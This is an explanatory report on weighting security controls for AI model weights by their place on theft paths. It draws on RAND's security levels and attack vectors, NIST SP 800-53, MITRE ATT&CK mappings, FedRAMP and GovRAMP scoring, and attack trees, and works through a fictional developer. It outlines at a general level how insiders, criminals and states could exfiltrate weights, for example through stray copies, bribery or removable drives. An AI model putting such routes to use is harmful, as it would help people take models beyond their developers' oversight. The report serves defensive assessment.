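# Weighting Model-Weight Security Controls by Their Place on Theft Paths

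## Model-weight security levels and why gaps differ in importance

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they hold nearly everything the model can do. For the largest models, they fill terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Developers therefore try to prevent exfiltration, which means taking a copy of the weights out of their control without permission. They rely on many safeguards, from guarded doors to encryption, and an assessor who finds some missing must decide how much each one counts. One method is path-based weighting, in which the assessor identifies the routes by which someone could steal the model weights, then gives a safeguard a larger share of the score if its absence opens more or easier routes.

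Suppose two developers are assessed against the same list. Developer A does everything on it except dispose carefully of printed documents, and Developer B does everything except keep track of copies of its model weights on the internal network. An assessor who counts missing items gives both the same mark. But terabytes of weights are too much to carry out on paper, so Developer A's lapse matters only if a discarded page contains something that helps with a later step, such as a password. At Developer B, a researcher may have left a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. Anyone who can get into that server, whether with a stolen login, through unpatched software or by walking up to it, can take the weights without going near the well-guarded originals.

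A *control* is a technical, physical or organisational measure meant to stop or detect an attack step. A *gap* is a missing control, and a *partial gap* is a control that is incomplete or only partly effective, such as a search for stray copies that leaves out the test servers. An *attack path* is a sequence of steps that takes an attacker from a starting point to a stolen copy of the model weights. A *control weight* is the share of a security score that one control carries. In a plain count, all control weights are equal, so each control on a list of 50 carries 2 percent of the score regardless of what it does.

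### RAND's attackers, attack vectors and levels

Both items in the example come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, a US policy research organisation. Most of the vocabulary for grading model-weight security also comes from this study. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and built its framework in stages.

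RAND's framework first sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. OC1 covers an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC5 covers operations that the most capable states mount only a handful of times, with about a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion. Each class includes the capacities of the ones below it.

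RAND then lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of advancing towards the model weights, in nine categories. Four categories are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it altogether. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, hard-to-get access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for instance), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. For most vectors, RAND found evidence that someone had used them in a real attack. It included a few others because experts thought them likely, or because several experts testified to attacks that are not public. RAND drew on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed attacker behaviour, but chose not to organise its vectors by it, so readers who want to connect the two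 have to match them themselves.

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the outcome a system can likely achieve against the matching category of attacker. An SL3 system, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations. The wording is softer at the top, where an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. For each level, RAND also gives a benchmark that lists the measures it estimates a system would need at minimum to achieve that outcome. The benchmarks are cumulative, so the SL4 list begins by requiring everything in SL1 to SL3.

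### What the feasibility scores assume

RAND asked its experts how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker and recorded the results on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 5 means more than 80 percent, and the scores between them cover equal bands of 20 percentage points. Social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) scores 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 across the five classes. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. Military takeover of a site scores 1 for every class except OC5, where it scores 2.

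These are the nearest thing in the study to raw material for control weights, so it matters what RAND asked the experts to assume:

- The chance is for a single operation against a single target. If a vector works one time in ten, ten independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the odds, and it credits the top states with more than 100 OC4 operations a year.
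- The attacker is whichever member of the class is best at that vector. OC3 holds both criminal syndicates and insiders, so an OC3 score for one vector may describe a disgruntled employee and the score for the next a hacking group. No single attacker need have both strengths.
- The victim is an average technology company at about SL1. Where a vector consists of beating a particular defence, RAND assumes that the defence exists. The low scores for penetrating physical hardware security therefore describe a company that has such hardware, and offer no comfort to one that lacks it.
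- Success means that the step brings the attacker closer to the model weights, even if other steps must follow before there is anything to steal.
- The estimate also covers willingness. An attack that a group could carry out but would judge too costly or too risky gets a lower score.

The figures are rough. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a true average, and the experts disagreed far more about some vectors than others. An attack with a score of 1 could still have up to a one-in-five chance of success, which is high when the target is a frontier model.

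### From scores to lists of measures

RAND places a measure against a given attack vector in the lowest security level whose class of attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so the insider threat programme appears in the SL3 benchmark. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's physical emissions, first score above 1 at OC4, so RAND begins to require protection against the simplest of them at SL4.

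Applying the same test to all 38 vectors gives the tally in the last column below.

| Attacker and matching level | Upper end of the class | Vectors that first score above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | 10 |
| OC2, SL2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | 5 |
| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | 14 |
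| OC4, SL4 | 100 people in varied professions, a year, $10 million, state resources | 8 |
| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | 1 |

More than a third of the attack vectors first appear at SL3, the level that adds insiders and organised crime as threats. SL5 adds only military takeover. It differs from SL4 mostly in how strong the defences must be, since nearly every kind of attack is already included at SL4.

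RAND's lists do not always follow the rule. Malicious placement of portable devices scores 2 even for OC1, so the rule alone would put routine sweeps for unauthorised devices in SL1, but they first appear in SL3. RAND says it also considered how measures interact and the need for several layers of defence, and that it settled the lists through rounds of consultation "rather than a strict formulaic process".

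RAND's security levels tie measures to attack vectors, and through them to attackers, but do not weight the measures. RAND uses the vector scores only as a threshold, which discards most of the information in them. At OC3, bribery scores 4, meaning it works at least 60% of the time, while direct access to zero-days at scale (a ready supply of software flaws that the vendor does not know about) scores 2, meaning it works at most 40% of the time. SL3 nevertheless introduces the measures against both and treats them equally. The threshold also does not reflect how many vectors a measure addresses. Multifactor authentication helps against social engineering, password cracking and exposed credentials, while careful disposal of printed paper helps against very little. RAND groups its measures by subject, such as access control or supply chain, and provides no table matching each measure to the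 vectors it counters.

A vector's feasibility score is a poor control weight for its measures, because it describes an SL1 victim and gives little indication of how hard the vector remains at a company that already meets most of SL3.

The shortcut also counts some vectors many times. A dozen measures may address stolen credentials, and each would receive the full score even though it might add little to the others.

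RAND intends the benchmarks to show whether a developer consistently falls short of what experts expect at a level, as opposed to reaching similar goals by slightly different means. It does not offer them as a scoring scheme. It calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects security teams to depart from them where circumstances differ. RAND comes closest to a ranking in its 2024 summary, which lists eight urgent priorities without attaching numbers to them. They include centralising all copies of the model weights, cutting the number of people with access and hardening the interfaces to the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the framework to the research know-how behind AI models. They too decline to prioritise measures within a level, on the grounds that such choices depend on the organisation.

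Counting lines on the benchmarks is also flawed because the lines differ greatly in size. One line on the SL4 list is compliance with FedRAMP High, a baseline of many controls that the US government uses for cloud services. Another is the use of strong random passwords. Splitting the FedRAMP line into its parts would change every developer's score even though their security stayed the same.

### The SL5 draft and the NIST catalogue

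The top level, SL5, now has a more formal document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). This first draft, version 0.1, was published for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that wants AI developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Current best practice at frontier developers does not reach that level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft standard concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, specialised chips, staff vetting and a physical limit on outbound data.

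Thiergart and colleagues wrote most of it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, which calls for them to implement controls from this catalogue, according to MITRE. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* counts 1,014 controls and control enhancements in 20 families as of the August 2025 release. Each has an identifier, and many have blanks for the organisation to fill in.

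An overlay adds guidance and fills in blanks without replacing the underlying text. For example, entry PE-3(8) requires access control vestibules at locations the organisation chooses. The vestibules are pairs of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another inside. Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's wording and discussion, set the locations to every entry and exit of the zones that handle protected information, and add that the doors need multifactor authentication and tailgating sensors. They say they chose this format because high-security organisations already trust the catalogue, those that use it can adopt the overlay easily, and the format shows exactly what SL5 adds.

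The shared identifiers are the main benefit for scoring. If someone has already worked out which attacker behaviours a catalogue control counters, an assessor can apply that work to the SL5 entry with the same identifier. RAND's measures have no such identifiers, so the assessor has to match them by hand.

Control weights worked out from the draft alone would be too large, because each weight is a share of a total and would shrink as missing controls were added. The draft is a partial overlay with entries in ten of the 20 families, and Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. They have yet to publish the detailed mapping to those baselines. NIST (2026) is more explicit about this in its own draft overlay for predictive AI, which assumes that the organisation has already implemented the catalogue's moderate-impact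 baseline.

Controls with the same identifier can also differ in strength. A developer with vestibules only at its front door has PE-3(8) in some form, but it has a partial gap against the SL5 setting. The rules for building construction, which Thiergart and colleagues take from US intelligence standards for secure facilities, have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53, so an assessor who relied only on catalogue identifiers would give walls, windows and soundproofing no control weight.

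### What a path-based score needs

To weight controls using these documents, an assessor needs a set of attack paths, a link from each control to the steps it can stop or detect, and a rule for calculating weights from the paths and links. RAND's attack vectors provide many of the steps but not the paths, and its feasibility scores don't cover the ways attackers combine vectors. The NIST catalogue provides a stable list of controls to link to those steps.

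The combining rule is the least settled of these, though RAND puts one constraint on it. Different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the model weights, so extra investment against one kind does not make up for a gap in another. A simple weighted average breaks that constraint, because Developer B could keep raising its average by improving its software defences while the forgotten copy on the same server stayed as easy to steal.

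## Control weights from existing MITRE ATT&CK mappings

The easiest way to get control weights is to reuse existing ones. Researchers and government programmes have already mapped NIST SP 800-53 controls to the entries they counter in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and some have turned these mappings into scores. An assessor who has matched a developer's safeguards to NIST identifiers can look up those scores. But all of this work concerned ordinary organisations, so the assessor also has to check whether the scores still make sense when the target is a copy of the model weights.

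### Tactics, techniques and the published links

ATT&CK divides attacker behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as initial access, lateral movement (getting from one machine to others) or exfiltration. A technique is a way of reaching that goal. Repeatedly guessing passwords, for instance, is a technique for credential access. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, counted 14 tactics and 188 techniques in version 10 of the main catalogue. MITRE takes its examples from public reports of attacks and lists the techniques that each known criminal group and piece of malware has used.

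The main set of links between ATT&CK and the NIST catalogue is *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings*, which contains more than 6,300 links. It comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group that works with industry. MITRE already suggests mitigations for many techniques, and the Center's analysts look for NIST controls that match each mitigation. For example, they link AC-7, which limits consecutive failed logins, to password guessing. A link means only that the control can help. As Rahman and Williams point out, it doesn't show whether the control stops the technique completely, or whether it works only alongside other controls.

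An assessor could set control weights just by counting the links in a mapping. One version of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping has 4,191 links, including 1,075 for access control, 946 for configuration management and five for media protection. If every link counted equally, access control would carry about 26 percent of the score and media protection about 0.1 percent.

Other control families would get no weight. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* excludes nine of the 20 families, including physical protection, personnel security, awareness training, audit and incident response. It covers technical measures that mitigate particular techniques, such as blocking USB devices, but not physical ones such as putting the system in a locked room. It also excludes controls that only monitor, and it does not map control enhancements separately. The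 interlocking doors of PE-3(8) are therefore excluded both as a physical measure and as an enhancement.

These choices suit the Center's purpose of helping security teams relate their technical controls to known attacks. They cause problems when someone converts the links into control weights, because a control that nobody tried to map looks the same as one that does nothing. The assessor should mark such controls "not scored" and find weights for them elsewhere.

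The Center is still producing such mappings. *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron and Bah, 2026) describes more than 900 links from a cloud industry control list to version 17.1 of ATT&CK, each with a written rationale. One control, automated testing of applications, can mitigate up to 20 techniques and sub-techniques.

### How FedRAMP grades a control

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, goes further and grades how much each control helps. Its method comes from .govCAR, a review procedure that the Department of Homeland Security adapted from a Defense Department method of 2015. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), presents .govCAR as a move away from compliance and towards defending against actual threats. The procedure has four steps, which Bokan and Santos, in *Managing Cybersecurity Risk Using Threat Based Methodology for Evaluation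 of Cybersecurity Architectures*, explain in detail:

1. List the attacker's possible actions, using a framework of behaviour seen in real attacks. The one that the US National Security Agency publishes has 186.
2. List the defences and where they sit on the network.
3. For each pair of defence and action, judge whether the defence can protect, detect or respond. Protecting means limiting or containing the action's effect in time to matter. Detecting means discovering the action in time to matter, which takes a sensor and some analysis of its data. Responding means supplying data that helps after the action has happened.
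4. Draw a heat map that ranks the actions by prevalence (how often they occur in real attacks) and by maneuverability (how many different actions would achieve the same objective).

The functions get separate grades because a defence can be good at one and useless at another. A firewall that silently drops all traffic on a port protects against attacks through that port but leaves no log of them. An intrusion detection system may raise an alarm without stopping the attack.

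In February 2021 the .govCAR team and the General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, scored the SP 800-53 controls in the FedRAMP High baseline against ATT&CK version 8.2, according to the trade news site Executive Gov. The grades for each function are limited, moderate, significant or not applicable, as Continuum GRC's *What Is the Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology in FedRAMP?* explains.

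The official guide to the dataset, FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Controls Scoring*, describes four worksheets. They hold each control's grades against every technique, the reasoning behind the grades, a heat-map value for each technique, and the resulting *protection value* of each control. The guide lists these columns without printing the formula that joins them. The simplest rule that fits is a weighted sum:

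Protection value of a control = sum over all techniques of [heat-map value × (protect + detect + respond)]

The example below applies this rule to invented figures. Each function gets a grade from 0 (no help) to 3 (significant help), and each cell shows the sum of the three functions' grades.

| Control | Phishing (heat 5) | Stolen credentials (heat 3) | Copying to a removable drive (heat 1) | Protection value | Control weight |
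|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log review | 2 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 51% |
| Configuration settings | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 39% |
| Limits on removable media | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10% |

Configuration settings, for example, have a protection value of 5 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 16. Each control's weight is its protection value divided by the total of 41.

FedRAMP's actual values range from 0 to 208.86, according to *Threat-Based Methodology*, a series of posts by Devo, which sells security-monitoring software. The highest value belongs to CM-6, which requires secure configuration settings throughout a system. A gap of 28.56 points separates the top seven controls from the rest. Devo also lists AU-6, the review of audit records, and several of its enhancements among the top scorers. Devo says all of the top seven relate to its product, so it has an interest in the ranking, but the figures come from FedRAMP's dataset.

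The Center's mapping leaves out AU-6, which ranks near the top of FedRAMP's table, because it excludes the whole audit family. Both tables link the same NIST catalogue to ATT&CK, but FedRAMP gives credit for detection and the Center doesn't. FedRAMP's choice makes more sense for model weights, because copying terabytes out of a network can take long enough for someone to notice if they are reading the logs.

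FedRAMP also sets a cutoff for protection values, and the lowest-scoring 20 percent of controls fall below it. Because the cutoff is relative, a fifth of the controls would fall below it even if all of them were useful. FedRAMP drew on the scoring when it revised its own baselines. An assessor of model-weight security should be more cautious about dropping controls below the cutoff, because a control that counters only rare attacks will tend to score low.

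### GovRAMP's weighted score

At least one assessment scheme, GovRAMP's Security Snapshot, already weights controls by their protection values. GovRAMP, formerly StateRAMP, is a non-profit that checks the security of cloud products for US state and local governments, and the Snapshot is its early-stage assessment of 40 controls. According to GovRAMP's *Single Security Snapshot*, the assessment has used these weights and given the result as a percentage since 1 January 2024.

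With the invented figures above, a provider that reviews its logs and configures its systems well, but places no limits on removable media, earns 37 of 41 points, or 90 percent. Counting controls equally would give it 67 percent.

The criteria are in the Snapshot Controls Matrix, which GovRAMP's *Document Library* presents as explaining how the score works. AWS lists malicious code protection (SI-3) and configuration settings (CM-6) among the more heavily weighted controls.

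The scheme is still running, and its rules have become stricter. GovRAMP's *Progressing Security Snapshot Program* repeats the assessment every quarter. Since 1 January 2026, a product has needed a score above zero before GovRAMP will list it publicly. Providers must also show improvement each quarter or risk removal from the list. However, the programme describes its scoring differently. It bases scores on a control's effect on readiness for further GovRAMP stages, its influence on overall security, and how much GovRAMP can see of the system. Products hosted with a provider that GovRAMP has already authorised score higher. These criteria are sensible, but they aren't protection values, so a developer judged under both descriptions might get two different scores.

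GovRAMP says participants improve their control performance by 40 to 60 percent within the first year. That suggests the score motivates providers to fix their controls. It is weak evidence that the control weights are right, since providers would presumably also improve under equal weights if their listing depended on the score. Scores are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether high scorers suffer fewer breaches.

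The choice of the 40 controls matters as much as their weights. GovRAMP chose the highest-scoring controls from its minimum requirements for a later stage. AWS sorts them into nine families, none of which is physical protection or personnel security. This is reasonable for a small software company that rents its servers, since the cloud provider secures the building. But an AI developer that keeps model weights in its own data centre could get full marks on such a list without securing its server room.

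### Counting techniques instead of grading controls

Rahman and Williams built control scores from the Center's links alone, without FedRAMP's grades. Theirs is an early attempt at a full set of metrics, covering 298 controls, 188 techniques and 669 "adversary entities" that ATT&CK lists. They propose seven metrics:

- *Technique coverage* is the number of techniques a control mitigates.
- *Tactic coverage* is the share of one tactic's techniques that it mitigates, and *mean tactic coverage* averages this share over all 14 tactics.
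- *Control redundancy* is the average number of other controls available for each technique the control mitigates. A low figure means that few substitutes exist.
- *Adversary coverage* is the share of adversaries for whom the control mitigates at least one technique. *Adversary technique coverage* is the average share of an adversary's techniques that it mitigates.
- *Mitigated risk* adds up the risk of every technique the control mitigates, where risk is likelihood times severity.

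Likelihood is the share of adversaries that use the technique. Severity is harder to estimate. Rahman and Williams treat a technique as more severe if attackers combine it with techniques from many other tactics. They calculate severity as C × e^(−h/8), where C is the number of those tactics and h is the average of 1 − p across them. For each tactic, p is the chance that an attacker who uses the technique also uses one from that tactic. In their example, attackers combine a command interpreter with techniques from four tactics, each with probability 0.5, so its severity is 4 × e^(−0.5/8), or 3.76. They combine phishing with techniques from only one tactic, with probability 1, so its severity is 1.

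The eight leading controls are these:

| Control | Techniques mitigated, of 188 | Mitigated risk | Share of exfiltration techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-4, system monitoring | 120 | 8.03 | 100% |
| CM-6, configuration settings | 111 | 7.37 | 78% |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | 97 | 6.70 | 67% |
| AC-3, access enforcement | 91 | 5.31 | 56% |
| CM-7, least functionality | 85 | 5.57 | 44% |
| CA-7, continuous monitoring | 84 | 6.32 | 78% |
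| AC-6, least privilege | 83 | 4.88 | 56% |
| SI-3, malicious code protection | 81 | 6.96 | 78% |

The same eight controls lead on every metric except redundancy because, according to Rahman and Williams, most of the other metrics build on the same count of mitigated techniques. They conclude that technique coverage is the most important of the seven metrics. A more elaborate scoring formula therefore changes little if the links stay the same, but changing the links can have a large effect, as AU-6 shows.

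Scores drop steeply below the top controls. Only 101 of the 298 controls mitigate any technique, and half of those mitigate six or fewer. AC-8, which displays a notice to users when they log in, mitigates one. Rahman and Williams found a group of 20 controls that together mitigate 134 of the 135 techniques that have any control. The remaining 53 techniques have none, and most of them help attackers look around a system or avoid its defences.

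The last column of the table is the most useful for model weights because it covers only the nine exfiltration techniques. Some controls rank higher or lower on this measure than on overall technique coverage. AC-4, which governs where information may flow, is not among the top ten for technique coverage but mitigates 78 percent of the exfiltration techniques. SI-7, which checks software and data for unauthorised changes, is in the top ten but mitigates 11 percent.

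Redundancy is the measure most relevant to theft paths, because a control with no substitutes may be the only thing in an attacker's way. But the mapping doesn't show whether controls linked to the same technique are substitutes or have to work together. ATT&CK's entry for poorly secured credentials, for example, has 35 linked controls. If any one of them would stop the attack, the other 34 are spare, but if the defence needs many of them in place together, every one matters. Rahman and Williams acknowledge this limitation.

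### Applying borrowed weights to the theft of model weights

Most of the problems come from the heat map. Its values depend on how often analysts have seen each technique, and most sightings are of common attackers. A count of public reports misses secret state operations, including the unpublished attacks that RAND's experts described. In the data that Rahman and Williams used, 544 of the 669 adversary entities are malware rather than groups of people. Each piece of malware counts as much as a state-backed team, even though malware can't use methods such as bribery.

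Suppose the model weights sit on a network with no internet connection, so the main worry is an insider with a removable drive. The assessor keeps every grade in the invented example but sets the heat values to 1 for phishing, 1 for stolen credentials and 5 for removable drives. The control weight for limits on removable media rises from 10 percent to 41 percent, moving from last place to first. The developer without those limits drops from 90 percent to 59 percent.

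An assessor could fix this by keeping FedRAMP's grades, which concern what a control does, and replacing the heat values with RAND's feasibility scores for the relevant class of attacker. Bribery would get a value of 1 against OC2 and 4 against OC3. The feasibility scores are rough, but they apply to the right attackers. Someone would first have to match RAND's attack vectors to ATT&CK techniques by hand.

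The matching would turn up very little for some vectors, because ATT&CK describes what attackers do to computer systems and covers bribery, break-ins and side channels thinly. The Center also excludes the control families that would counter bribery and break-ins. Borrowed weights would therefore be lowest for the building and vetting requirements that distinguish SL5 from ordinary good practice.

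Controls get no credit even against some purely digital steps. An attacker looking for Developer B's stray copies of the model weights would search through files and directories. Rahman and Williams found that 36 percent of adversaries use that technique and that no control in the mapping mitigates it. The stray copies make the search worthwhile, but Developer B would gain no points against it by removing them.

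Even with better grades and heat values, adding up techniques would ignore that an attack path has an order and that the attacker must get through every step. An outsider might need to steal credentials before copying the model weights to a drive, so a strong defence at either step could stop the theft. An insider with legitimate access skips the first step. Only the removable-drive column of the invented table matters for the insider, and the control with the 10 percent weight has half the points in that column, so no single set of heat values is right for both attackers.

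A sum also counts overlapping controls in full. The original .govCAR procedure handles this better. When Bokan and Santos combined three defences for mobile phones, they kept only the highest grade for each function against each action, so a second control that did the same job added nothing. This rule can give too little credit, since two moderate defences that fail for different reasons are better than one. It is still safer for scoring security, because a developer can't raise its score by adding controls against an attack it already handles.

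The .govCAR heat map also has a rough stand-in for alternative paths, called maneuverability, which counts the different actions that would achieve the same objective. If there are many, blocking one of them does little good. But the count is the same for every developer, while whether an attacker at Developer B has another way to the server depends on how Developer B has built its network.

### What ATLAS adds

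MITRE maintains a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024) describes it as modelled on ATT&CK and complementary to it. ATLAS includes attacks that security researchers have only demonstrated, as well as those that criminals or states have carried out. It is therefore a better place than ATT&CK to look for methods that a capable attacker could use but nobody has yet reported in a real attack.

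ATLAS is small by comparison. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, has 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). With so few cases, counting how often each technique occurs would produce mostly noise. The same version added a "technique maturity" field, which grades the evidence for each technique, starting with those that have worked only in a research setting. Cunningham (2026) reports that ATLAS has since added techniques, mitigations, case studies and a maturity filter.

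An assessor could use maturity in place of prevalence for attacks on AI systems. Controls against a technique that works in the laboratory would then get some weight even if the technique has no recorded victims. But maturity shows only that an attack is possible, and a state choosing how to steal model weights will care more about cost and the risk of discovery. FedRAMP scored its controls against ATT&CK, so the assessor would have to grade their protection against ATLAS techniques from scratch. ATLAS also adds little coverage of bribery and break-ins, which are not specific to AI.

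### The case for a shared table

People who favour weights borrowed from existing mappings can accept much of this and still argue that the alternatives are worse. Bokan and Santos report, anecdotally, that security chiefs admit to basing most spending decisions on vendors' recommendations and marketing. A public table built from observed attacks is a clear improvement on that. It also saves effort. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says its mappings spare organisations the baseline work, so they can focus on the threats in their own environment.

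The stronger argument for using the table is that outsiders can audit it. FedRAMP published the grades with the reasons, conditions and related controls that the scorers considered, so a developer that thinks a grade is too low can point to the cell and say why. Rahman and Williams released their data and code so that others can repeat the calculation when ATT&CK or the mapping changes. An assessor who draws up attack paths in private and announces only the resulting weights provides neither the reasons nor the data and code, and a developer with a poor score would have good reason to be suspicious. Assessors who use the same table also start from the same weights, even if they disagree about whether a control is in place.

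This is a good argument for using borrowed weights at SL1 and SL2, where the attackers resemble those in the public reports. It weakens at SL3, which adds insiders, and has little force at SL4 and SL5. Publishing the table makes its errors easier to find, but doesn't supply weights for controls that nobody scored.

Public tables also go out of date. FedRAMP's scorers used version 8.2 of ATT&CK, and the Center's 2026 cloud mapping uses version 17.1. FedRAMP warns that its information may not reflect the latest threats and offers it for general information only.

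The assessor can combine the public table with private values. The FedRAMP worksheets keep grades, heat values and totals separate, so the assessor can replace the heat values, add rows for bribery and physical entry, and leave the rest alone. If the assessor publishes the original and adjusted control weights side by side, a developer can see which part of its score comes from FedRAMP and which from the assessor's judgement.

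## Drawing the paths by which model weights could be stolen

Borrowed control weights don't reflect the order of steps in an attack or the other routes a particular developer leaves open. To include these, the assessor has to draw the attack paths for that developer and mark which controls lie on each one. Security analysts mostly use attack trees and attack graphs for this.

### Attack trees

An *attack tree* starts with the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into smaller steps. The attacker needs to complete only one of the steps below an OR node, but all of the steps below an AND node. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the idea to 1991, when Weiss adapted the diagrams engineers use to study equipment failures. The paper counts more than 30 related methods.

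Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), the usual reference, uses a safe as its example. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for someone to install it badly. These are alternatives, so they sit under an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so these two steps sit under an AND node.

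The analyst then estimates the cost of each lowest step and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest option, and an AND node costs the sum of its parts. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Raising that person's salary might push the bribe to $80,000, but the attacker's cost would rise only to $60,000, the cost of using threats instead. A control's effect therefore depends on the alternatives it leaves open.

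Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give a formal definition. A tree is a set of nodes, each with a type and a list of children. Nodes without children are basic attack steps, which the analyst doesn't divide further. An attack is any set A of basic steps, and three rules determine whether it succeeds at a given node:

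- A basic step succeeds if it is in A.
- An OR node succeeds if at least one of its children succeeds.
- An AND node succeeds if all of its children succeed.

An attack works if its steps achieve the goal at the top node of the tree. It is *minimal* if removing any one step would make it fail. In one of their examples, a thief can get a PIN code either by stealing a notebook or by both intercepting transactions and breaking weak encryption. These are the tree's two minimal attacks. Assessors use "attack paths" to mean minimal attacks, since each contains only the steps that one theft requires.

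There is also a sequential AND, for steps that must happen in a set order. Under the plain definition, extra steps never make a successful attack fail. This assumption favors the attacker, because in practice each extra step is another chance for somebody to notice the attack.

### Attack graphs

*A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) defines an *attack graph* as a set of states, the possible transitions between them, the states where an attacker may start, and the states where the attacker has succeeded. One state might be having an ordinary user's account on a particular machine, and a transition might be using a software flaw to reach the next machine. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing) describes the graph as a compact representation of all the paths that end in success. Unlike an attack tree,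 it can have several goals and contain loops.

Red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to test it, used to draw these graphs by hand. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002), in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, considered this impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. They instead used a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever break a stated rule. The analyst describes the network and the intruder, and states a rule such as "the intruder never controls this server". If the rule can fail, the model checker produces a sequence of steps that breaks it, and the analyst's software combines such sequences into a graph. The number of states makes this difficult. If each machine is either compromised or not, 20 machines have more than a million combinations.

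*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a tool of the same name that can handle larger networks. The tool stores facts about the network, such as which machines can connect and which have known flaws. It also stores general rules, such as that an attacker who can reach a machine with a certain kind of flaw can run code on it. It applies the rules to the facts until no new facts follow. Once the initial facts are collected, the analysis takes seconds for a network of thousands of machines. On a real network with hundreds of users, MulVAL found a policy violation caused by software flaws, and the administrators took action. It could analyze about 84 percent of the Red Hat Linux bugs reported in a standard format.

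Graphs suit networks that the assessor can scan. Ou and colleagues point out that a flaw's effect depends on interactions among many parts of the network, which are hard for a person to follow. A tool can trace these interactions, and the assessor can rerun it whenever the network changes. Trees suit attacks through people, premises and suppliers, because a scan can't identify risks such as an employee who might take a bribe. Trees also let specialists work separately. A guard-force expert can draw the building branch while someone else draws the supplier branch, and both then join under a shared OR node.

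The division isn't absolute. Konsta and colleagues describe ATSyRA, a tool that generates attack trees for military buildings from a description of the building and the attacker's abilities, though somebody still has to write that description. For most developers, the practical choice is an attack tree for the whole theft, with an attack graph for the network branch.

### What to protect, and from whom

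The first step in building an attack tree is to define the asset, here a usable copy of the model weights. This definition is narrow enough that everyone can tell whether a path reaches the asset. A broader one would include the research know-how behind the model, since a thief may want both. But know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal some of it in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues needed 44 attack vectors for know-how, compared with 38 for model weights. It is better to draw a second tree for know-how than to put both goals in one.

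The assessor then lists the places that hold the asset. RAND names five environments: model training, research on trained models, internal deployment, deployment through a public interface, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself. Drawing one tree for all five avoids the familiar mistake of examining the well-guarded serving system and forgetting the copy on a researcher's server. Separate trees are easier to draw and check, because the staff, buildings and controls differ between environments. If the assessor draws separate trees, they belong under a single OR node at the end, because a thief needs only one copy.

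The second step is to choose the class of attacker. As Schneier says, the attacker's skill, access, money and tolerance for risk determine which branches matter. Organised criminals may resort to blackmail, for example, but bored students seldom do. An assessor can draw only the branches the chosen class could manage, which gives a smaller diagram, or draw them all and mark the lowest class that could use each. Marking takes longer, but it avoids redrawing the tree when the developer moves from SL3 to SL4.

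The rest of this report illustrates the method with a fictional developer that keeps its model weights in one data centre and serves the model to the public from there. The assessor models only this environment and chooses OC4, which covers the standard operations of leading state groups as well as insiders and criminal gangs.

### From entry points to whole paths

The third step is to list the ways an attacker could reach the weights. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 2*, part of a guide to threat modelling, distinguishes between theory about what could happen, including attacks nobody has yet used, and evidence of what attackers have done to similar organisations or technology. Paths based on evidence are easier to justify when a developer objects to its score, but they leave out unreported attacks. The guide recommends using both, starting with a broad brainstorm and then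 adding observed techniques.

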